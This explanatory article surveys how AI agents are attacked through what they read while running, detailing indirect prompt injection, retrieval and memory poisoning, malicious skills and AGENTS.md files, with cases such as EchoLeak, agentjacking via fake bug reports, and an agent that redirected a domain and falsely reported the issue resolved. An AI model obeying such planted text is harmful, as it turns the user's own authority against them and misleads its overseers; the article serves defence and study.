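# Agentic AI as an attack surface: runtime supply chains, exploits and defences

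## How AI agents take on dependencies while they run

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by reading outside material and calling tools, often over many steps. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent can search the web, open a mailbox, install software and pay for a hotel room, using the permissions of the person or company it works for.

Much of what steers an AI agent reaches it while it is running, rather than being fixed by its developers when they built it. This material is the agent's runtime supply chain, and it includes web pages and other documents, stored notes, tools and their descriptions, and downloaded code. Anyone who supplies some of this material has a chance to steer the agent, and may not need to break into anything to do so.

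### Once round the loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in inputs from its environment, keeps track of its state across turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. In practice, these abilities form a loop. The agent receives a goal, reads an input, reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and uses that result to decide what to do next.

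A tool is a function an agent can call to act outside the model, such as by sending an email or running code. The model only produces text. When it writes a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this loop with an AI agent that books corporate travel. The agent has to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel near the venue. It searches the web for conference hotels and reads the top results, including a blog post that claims one hotel offers a corporate discount through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The agent then downloads a Python library that the post recommends and runs it to use the API.

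Nobody at the company had heard of the blog or the library when they deployed the agent, yet by the end of the task a stranger's code is running on the company's behalf. The post may be honest, but the agent would have taken the same steps if it were malicious.

### What feeds the context window

At every turn, the model works from its context window, the text available to it at that moment, which mixes instructions with fetched data. For the travel agent, that text would include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, a list of available tools, the blog post and the agent's earlier reasoning.

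Some of the information an agent uses comes from retrieval, which means searching a document store for passages and adding them to the context window. Some comes from long-term memory, which holds records the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. Chu distinguishes long-term memory from the active conversation, short-term stores that last one session, and procedural memory, which holds learned ways of using tools. An AI travel agent might note in long-term memory that a certain blog is good for discounts and consult the note before the next trip.

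Agents increasingly get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. In MCP's documented architecture, a host application coordinates the model and creates a separate client for each server, which may run on the same machine or remotely. The host enforces security policy and handles the user's consent, and a server is not supposed to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. These measures limit the information a server can access, but they do much less to control what it sends to the model, including the plain-language descriptions the model uses to choose among tools.

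A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill is a folder built around one instruction file. The documentation for Agent Skills, now an open standard, divides its use into three stages:

1. Discovery. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill.
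2. Activation. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context window.
3. Execution. The agent follows the instructions, opening further files or running bundled code where it needs to.

Code in a skill can run without the model ever reading it. In Anthropic's example, a script extracts the fields of a PDF form, and neither the script nor the PDF enters the context window. This saves space, but a model that could have noticed something odd in the script may never see it. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others before use.

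People find skills through registries, much as programmers find code libraries. A registry is a public catalogue from which users or agents install tools, skills or software packages. *MalSkills* (2026) names ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP among the registries for skills.

### Dependencies with and without a list

Ordinary software also has a supply chain, because most programs depend on libraries. Developers declare the libraries they need in a manifest file, and a lockfile records the exact versions. A team can scan those versions for known flaws and check their signatures before release. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all the parts.

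The software supply chain is still vulnerable. In 2020 intruders inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and the breach affected about 18,000 organisations. But Orion was a known product on known machines, so the US government could order its agencies to disconnect them.

Jiang and colleagues set the two kinds of supply chain side by side, roughly as follows.

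| | Ordinary software | An agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| When dependencies resolve | At build or deployment | During use |
| What they are | Libraries and binaries | Documents and other context, APIs, tools |
| Shape | One-way, from supplier to user | Cyclic, because outputs can return as inputs |
| Where attackers aim | Flaws in code | The meaning of what the model reads |
| Who supplies them | A verified vendor | Whatever source the agent consults |

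Ordinary dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows from supplier to user never leads back to the start. An agent's dependencies can form loops, because it may write a page on a company wiki that it, or another agent, reads next week. Through such loops, one deceived agent can pass the instructions that deceived it to others.

The left-hand column makes ordinary software look somewhat better than it is. SolarWinds was a verified vendor and was still compromised, and plenty of conventional programs fetch material while they run. The more durable difference is whether anyone could list the dependencies in advance. Nobody could do this for the travel agent, because its dependencies are determined by which hotel pages rank highest on the day of the search.

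Skills could list their dependencies, but the format has no standard way to declare them. A skill may instead mention a dependency in its header, in a sentence of its instructions or in a script. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program to recover these mentions from 1.43 million public skills, a total that had grown ninefold in three months. They found that 8.92% of skills depend on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on external services such as MCP servers.

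A skill that calls another skill inherits its dependencies, which hides still more of them from anyone who reads only the top-level skill. More than 70% of the packages that Jia and colleagues traced in the npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) registries were inherited this way. Names don't reliably identify skills either, since 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other. These counts rest on a program's reading of informal prose, but when Jia and colleagues checked it against human labels, it had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false finds) of 0.95 out of 1.

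Installing one skill can also install other components. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found remote skill registries in four of them. One agent, Codex, automatically installs the MCP servers that a skill declares as dependencies, optionally prompting the user first, so a person who chose one skill may end up with software from several suppliers.

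### The attacker's position

Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only some content or a tool, and has not touched the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its system prompt or the computers that host it. They call this attacker a "runtime supplier", by analogy with a programmer who maintains a malicious package.

A malicious supplier can put content where an agent is likely to look, such as a web page, a shared document or a comment, or publish a deceptive tool in a public registry. The agent then fetches the content or tool as part of its normal work. The supplier may want to divert the agent from its task, obtain confidential material from its context window, or make it spread the same content.

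Chu's threat model is wider and includes attackers who tamper with models before deployment. Without those attackers, the assumption is fairly modest, since almost anyone can write a blog post. It remains an open question why an AI agent should follow instructions in one.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

The old telephone network had the same problem. It carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who produced the right tones could operate the switches. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that this was fixed by a redesign in the 1980s, when a standard called SS7 began sending the commands on a separate channel, so callers could no longer operate the switches by whistling into the phone.

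Databases had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent will read, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against comparing it to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C points out that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sequence and has no separate channel for commands.

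Developers tag the text a model receives as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to rank these sources. Chu lists the usual order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment, and observes that most agents in effect reverse it by trusting whatever the environment returns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

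In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. Text from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's.

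In that model, the style of a passage outweighed its label in the one gardening transcript. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, where text in a user's style registered mostly as the user's even inside a tool tag. The measure also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

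Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot close it completely. A standard model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the same token receives the same vector whoever wrote it. Suppose one sees only such a vector and has to guess whether its source was trusted, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

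P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the vectors from trusted text differ in distribution from those of untrusted text. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. A distance of 0.98 would still leave one guess in a hundred wrong. Since untrusted vectors also feed into the computation that selects a tool, Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working purely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that a mere change of encoding will never change what the model authorises.

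The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not measure how often a given model will fail. For raw token vectors, the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for the richer representations deeper in the network, which weakens the argument. The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce separation by construction, such as those with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with an external program that decides which tool calls are allowed.

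Changing tokens' vectors helps a model separate instructions from data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate a token's vector by a fixed amount whenever the token arrives as data, so the model can tell the two apart from its first layer. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in the data and checked whether the model carried it out. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for versions of the same models that relied on delimiters and prompts. On one standard test of indirect injection, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. This is a real improvement for models with no dedicated safety training, but the method is still far from reliable enough to use without other defences.

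### The confused deputy

A model that mistakes data for instructions does limited harm if it can only produce text, but the harm grows with the authority the agent holds. Security engineers have an older term for this problem, the "confused deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using that authority for someone who lacks it.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's short 1988 account of an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also specify a file for debugging output. One user specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

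Each line of the compiler's code was correct in isolation, but the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The compiler would have written its debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

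An agent is in a similar position, since the travel agent is allowed to spend the company's money and the blogger is not. Hardy's compiler could be misled only through a file name, but an agent may treat any sentence in its context window as a request. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, since nobody can promise to prevent the confusion.

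### Four conditions for a safe tool call

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a checklist. Their paper organises earlier research and reports no experiments of its own; the success rates it quotes come from other people's tests, and the "zero-trust" architecture it recommends is a proposal. Its use is in showing where a tool call can go wrong. Secure use of a tool, on their account, depends on four conditions:

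- The right identity: the identifier that the agent settles on refers to the tool that was meant.
- A match with intent: the chosen tool does what the user asked for.
- Bounded authority: the call obeys least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs.
- Unaltered code: what loads and runs is the code of the authenticated tool.

They hold that breaking any one of these is enough to cause harm outside the model. The travel agent puts several at risk because it takes the library's name from a blog, nobody has authenticated the code, and the library may run with every permission the agent has.

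The conditions apply at different moments. In the discovery phase the agent turns an intention into the identifier of a tool, and identity and intent are at stake. In the implementation phase it loads the code behind that identifier. Invocation comes last, and Jiang and colleagues write it as

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

The agent runs tool T with arguments θ in a context C, which includes the agent's credentials and the resources it can reach. The call returns an output o and causes side effects Δ, such as a payment or a deleted file. The less C contains, the more tightly the agent's authority is bounded.

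The checklist does not adequately cover the arguments θ. Suppose the blog post leads the travel agent to book the wrong hotel through the company's genuine booking tool and within its spending limit. The identity is right, the tool suits the request, the permissions are proper and the code is intact, but the company still pays for a room nobody wanted. Jiang and colleagues call this failure argument injection and trace it to a missing constraint between a tool's arguments and the effects those arguments may have, but they did not make that constraint a fifth condition.

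## Hidden instructions in the content an agent reads

The blogger in the travel example could use a paragraph in the post to instruct any AI agent reading it to look up the employee's itinerary and send it to an outside address. If the agent complied, the blogger would have carried out an indirect prompt injection without stealing a password or contacting the employee.

### From planted text to tool call

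Within a single session, the attack has five steps. The attacker places text, the agent fetches it during a normal task, the text enters the context window, the model treats it as an instruction, and a tool call or disclosure follows. A failure at any step stops the attack.

An attacker has to put the instructions somewhere that outsiders can write to and the agent will read. Email works well because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Strangers can often post product reviews and bug reports too, but they usually can't edit an internal wiki. The instructions can be invisible to people, because software that prepares a web page or an email for a model often extracts all the words, including any hidden from human readers by their colour or size.

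Whether the agent fetches the text depends mostly on what the user asks for. Someone has to want a hotel in Berlin, and the blog post has to rank high enough in the search results. In a mailbox or document store, a retrieval system typically compares passages with the user's question and passes on only the closest few. A planted email about invoices may go unretrieved for months if the user asks only about holidays.

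Before fetched text reaches the model, the software around the model may truncate a long page, remove invisible text, or check the page with a classifier, a smaller model that flags likely injections.

The attack then works only if the model mistakes the text for an instruction. This doesn't happen every time, and the share of attacks that succeed varies widely between models.

Finally, the agent must be able to do what the attacker wants. For theft, it needs access to something worth stealing and a way to send it out. An assistant that can read a mailbox but can't send mail, open links or load outside images may try to follow the hidden instructions and still leak nothing to the attacker. A confirmation prompt can also stop the attack if the user reads it. An attacker who only wants to distort the agent's answer doesn't need the agent to have any tools.

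The chance that one planted text succeeds is therefore a product:

P = f × r × o × a

Here f is the chance that the agent fetches the text, r the chance that the text then reaches the model, o the chance that the model obeys it, and a the chance that the agent can complete the action. With invented values of 10%, 80%, 25% and 50%, P is 1%. An attack on one chosen victim would usually fail at that rate, but an attacker who sends 10,000 emails at almost no cost could expect about 100 successes.

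A laboratory test that starts with the text already in the model's context sets f and r in the formula to 100%, so the same attack would score 12.5%.

### An attacker outside the conversation

Prompt injection began with users typing instructions to a model. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name that September. In February 2023 a Stanford student typed directly into Microsoft's Bing Chat, telling it to ignore its earlier directions, and got it to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney.

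That same month, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker outside the conversation could affect an application's users remotely by controlling some of the text it retrieved. They classified the possible threats and demonstrated several of them on applications they had built for the purpose and on real systems such as Bing Chat.

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers ran most of these experiments by hand, on their own test beds. The experiments showed that the attack was possible, but the observations were qualitative and give little idea of how often it would succeed.

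Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules to get something the developer forbids. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want an action that users request every day, such as searching a mailbox or running a diagnostic program. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection here, since the request is harmful only because of who makes it. The developer may also be unable to ban the attacker's account, because someone who plants an email may not have one.

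Images and sound can carry instructions too. Models that accept pictures or audio convert them into vectors and process them alongside the vectors for words. An agent that works from screenshots can read an instruction in an advertisement much as it reads one in a web page's text, and a recording can contain a spoken instruction. Slight changes to pixels or sound waves can also push a model towards a chosen output while the picture or recording seems normal to people. These changes are harder to prepare than written or spoken instructions because they usually require detailed knowledge of the target model or a similar one. A filter that scans only text will miss all of these attacks.

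### EchoLeak

The best-known case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system in the title of their case study. "Real-world" refers to the product, which had paying customers, while the exploit was created by researchers.

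EchoLeak required an outsider only to send an employee an email. Copilot could read that email along with the organisation's other material. If it followed the instructions in the email, it could collect data from that material and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak as a combination of four parts: the attacker's email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these parts prevents the leak.

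An earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, leaked data only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) recounts that this attack also began with an email. Copilot searched the user's inbox and added what it found to the link, in a form the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

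In EchoLeak, the request went out automatically. The employee didn't have to open the email either, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering a question about something else. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little the employee had to do, though, since they still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that both records still describe a flaw that exposes information over a network without requiring special privileges or any action by the user.

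Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security's researchers disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. There is public evidence only of a demonstration, though an attack could have gone unnoticed.

Researchers found a similar weakness, called ShadowLeak, in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an email with visually hidden instructions could make it find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The request went out from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might not have detected it. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no sign of a campaign against real victims.

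### Agentjacking

An injection against an office assistant typically leaks data. Coding agents can also run programs, so an injection against one can run an attacker's code on a developer's computer.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a project's reporting key. These keys are public so that websites can report crashes from visitors' browsers. Coding agents can read the reports through Sentry's MCP server.

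Tenet's researchers submitted fake error reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent followed the advice and ran the recommended program with the developer's permissions. Tenet named the attack "agentjacking".

Three figures from this research have circulated widely, and they measure different parts of the attack:

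- Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys through which an outsider could submit a fake report. This is a count of places to plant text. Many of those organisations may have no coding agent that reads Sentry's reports.
- More than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, so here the attack worked from beginning to end. Hackread's *Agentjacking* puts these agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion.
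- The success rate was 85% across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes this figure to controlled tests, so it probably leaves out the chance that a developer never asks about the error.

Tenet's test involved agents belonging to real organisations, but they ran a harmless package that Tenet had written. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised, which is accurate only in the sense that Tenet's code ran there. Tenet warned that a malicious package could have taken passwords and cloud access keys, but it did not report that anyone had stolen them this way.

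All three figures come from Tenet, a startup that sells companies protection from misbehaving agents. Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch such an attack is "at the agent's runtime", which suits its commercial interests. Independent replication would therefore be useful, though the basic mechanism is not in much doubt.

The researchers also tried telling the agents to treat tool output as untrusted. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the agents ran the code anyway (Muncaster, 2026). Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that this happens because an agent investigating an error treats the fix as the result of its own reasoning, so it does not apply the warning about outside data.

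Sternberg infers this from the agents' behaviour. This inference fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a passage can outweigh its label inside a model. It also suggests that planted text may work better if it resembles the next step of the task than if it demands a change of subject.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string from the demonstration. The filter does little against a reworded report. Sentry's claim that the problem can't be defended against is harder to dismiss, because an error tracker has to accept whatever text a failing program produces and can't control what a customer's agent does with it.

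Sternberg accepts part of this argument but doesn't excuse anyone. Sentry can't see what happens inside the customer's agent, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate installation from a malicious one. He compares this to the early days of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to settle who was responsible for what. In the meantime, he advises companies to map where their agents operate and to look first at the tools that bring in public data. Tenet has released a free program, Agent-JackStop, to harden Cursor and Claude Code against such instructions.

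In August Tenet extended the work to other monitoring services, under the name "ghostjacking". SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one demonstration involving the web security company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded the request's text in a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log, redirected the organisation's domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

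A similar demonstration used alerts in Datadog, another monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys. As with Sentry, the agent read text from outsiders in a tool its owners trusted.

Source code can also carry instructions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration attack on Claude Code and Codex while they checked a software library for security flaws. The researchers spread instructions across the library's code, which led the agents to run code the researchers had chosen. Both agents were in modes that let them work with little supervision, and the attack needed no MCP server or added skill. This is a problem for security reviews because people request them when they don't yet trust the code.

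### Guidance files and missing packages

Some websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short guide to the site and often explains how to install a product. Its name resembles that of robots.txt, an older file that lists pages search engines should not crawl. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, points out that llms.txt neither grants nor blocks access, and that no crawler has to read it.

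In August 2026 news outlets reported on a study of these files by researchers at Pandex. The study covered 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 sites, a guidance file pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Some names had typing errors, some belonged to products that had since moved or closed, and some may have been invented by a language model that wrote the documentation.

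Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports a total of 237 faulty references, not sites. The two outlets also give different numbers of files, 8,265 in TechRadar and 8,565 in Tom's Hardware, so one of them probably made a mistake.

Anyone could register one of the missing names and supply the software that agents would install when following a company's own instructions. The researchers did this with harmless packages that sent a message back to them when run. The first message arrived four minutes after the packages went live, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reports that one came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, followed by "a few dozen more". The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

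Unlike in the other cases, nobody tampered with the text. The company wrote the instructions for agents to follow, and the outsider supplied only the package named in them. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing wrong with the file, and even an agent that perfectly separated its user's instructions from everyone else's might install the package if the user had asked it to follow the documentation. Of Jiang and colleagues' four conditions for a safe tool call, identity fails first, because the name no longer refers to the software the company meant.

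It is hard to judge how many agents are at risk. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found that 28% of 137,210 domains published an llms.txt file but that nobody had ever requested 97% of those files. Another company, Semrush, watched one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers. These findings suggest that most such files have few readers, but they are compatible with the Pandex experiment, because crawlers collect pages in bulk, whereas a coding agent may look for a guidance file only when it has something to install. A message from a package also shows only that the package ran, and the agent might have found the same outdated name elsewhere in the documentation.

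TechRadar reports that neither the agents' makers nor the companies with outdated files responded. It recommends that companies clean up their documentation and think carefully before letting agents run commands. It also says agents should stop treating documentation as something to execute, but doesn't expect that to happen soon. That change is difficult partly because people often use coding agents to follow installation instructions for them.

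The Pandex packages did no damage, but the researchers also found one case where someone had already used the trick with real malware, Tom's Hardware reports. This was a real attack, unlike EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Tenet's tests.

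## Poisoned memory, knowledge stores and instruction files

Suppose an email falsely claims that its recipient wants copies of all invoices sent to an outside address. An agent without long-term memory may leak one invoice if it acts on the claim. An agent with long-term memory may save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window. This example comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how planted text survives in agents' memories.

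Jiang and colleagues separate attacks that end with the session from those that persist into later ones. To persist, the planted material must be stored somewhere the agent will look again, such as a document collection it searches, its long-term memory, or the instruction and settings files that coding agents load at startup.

### Document collections

A retrieval system may search millions of passages, and outsiders can often add to them. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page for a crawler to collect, and an employee can add a file to a company's internal store. Like a planted email, a planted passage can go unretrieved for months before it matches a question, possibly from someone the attacker has never heard of.

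In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried to make question-answering systems give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Their attacker could add texts to the collection but couldn't read the existing ones or query the language model. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. Without access to the program that ranks the passages, the attack on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions, respectively. In this setting, the success rate was at least 88% on all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

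Five passages in 2.7 million is about 0.0002% of the collection, but the attack was less remarkable than that proportion suggests, because the system passed only the five best-matching passages to the model. Five planted texts could therefore take every place. In the smallest collection, they made up about 96% of what the system retrieved, which left the model almost no other text to draw on.

The planted texts contained false claims but no commands, so a filter for injected commands would have missed them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, that uses only one planted text per question and outperformed earlier methods. An attacker may therefore not need to crowd out the legitimate passages.

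In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents that consult examples of past tasks before acting. When a request contained a particular trigger phrase, the agent retrieved planted examples and copied a harmful action from them, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by only 0.74% on average, so the agent's owner would have noticed little.

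The researchers planted 20 records among 23,000 for the driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent and 2 among 700 for a hospital-records agent. The models were GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. According to the abstract, the attacks had an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, but the detailed results are weaker. In 81.2% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was a planted one, but the intended harm followed in only 62.6%. For the hospital-records agent, the planted records made up nearly 0.3% of the store, which is more than the abstract's 0.1%.

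Even the 62.6% is hard to interpret. On the hospital agent, all the retrieved records were planted in only 9.4% of a rival method's tests, yet that method scored 45.8% for harm. Partly poisoned retrievals, or mistakes the agent would make anyway, may explain some of that score.

AgentPoison also requires a lot from the attacker, who must write to the store and then get the trigger phrase into the victim's request.

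### Notes the agent keeps

An agent writes its own long-term memory, so an attacker can poison it without direct access to the store. The attacker only has to get the agent to read some text and save it, or a summary of it. Before each new task, the memory system looks for relevant notes and adds them to the context window, so a planted note has no effect until the agent gets a task that resembles it.

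*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user asks questions that lead the agent to record faulty reasoning. When another user later asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and repeats the reasoning. In the paper's medical example, it looks up the wrong patient's prescriptions. The attacker needs neither write access to the agent's memory nor a trigger in the victim's request.

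Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a hospital-records agent and a general question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the attacker got the records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the faulty reasoning in 76.8%. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory, which Dong and colleagues consider common in agent frameworks. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to pose as the victim, for instance by taking over the victim's account.

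Later researchers doubted that such results would hold outside the laboratory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls MINJA's test conditions largely idealised. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that many attacks assume access to the memory or to the user's credentials. They also criticise Zombie Agents, an attack through malicious web pages, because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that discards duplicates would prevent.

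*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested newer models and found that the success of the complete attack, from storing a memory to changing later behaviour, depended heavily on what the user asked next. When the request was close to the planted memory's subject, the attack changed a model's answers in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and an agent's actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. When the request was about something else, the highest rates were 1% for answers and 5% for actions.

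The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product saved the planted memory 24 times. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the result doesn't estimate how often a new attack would succeed. It also doesn't measure whether the saved memories later caused harm.

Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark in it that measured attacks across sessions. Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo, from November 2026, measures such attacks on five open-source memory systems. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna carry out sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and planted the attack text once, in a tool's output in an early session. The memory started empty in one set of runs and already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation in another.

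The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Another model had repeatedly revised the "tuned" text to suit the memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Empty at start | Empty at start, tuned text | With earlier history | Runs with history affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
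| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, one always in view | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Each rate is the share of tasks in which the system retrieved the planted text, multiplied by the share of those in which the agent followed it. For A-MEM with untuned text this is 89.8% × 23.4%, or 21.0%, and for Graphiti 33.4% × 23.2%, or 7.8%. The agent followed retrieved text about equally often in both cases, so Graphiti did better because it retrieved the text less often. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word but left it out of the short facts it returned to the agent.

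When memory already contains history, more entries compete for retrieval, which seems to explain most of the drop. The runs with history also mixed different kinds of task, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but every system's rate was lower than in mixed runs without history. An agent with a nearly empty memory therefore looks considerably more exposed than one that has been in use for months.

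A rate of 5% per task can still do damage over time. The runs with history averaged about 22 tasks, and the agent obeyed the planted text at least once in 45.2% of the Memora runs.

### Files that load at every start

Coding agents also take standing instructions from plain text files. Developers put a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to explain, for example, how to test the code. Claude Code's version is called CLAUDE.md. The agent reads the file when it starts in that folder, whatever the user asks, and treats it as guidance for the work. A colleague, the developer of a downloaded project or a program running on the computer can write such a file, which then affects every later session in the folder.

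On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found an attacker's AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a corporate customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a known malicious package from the npm registry. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

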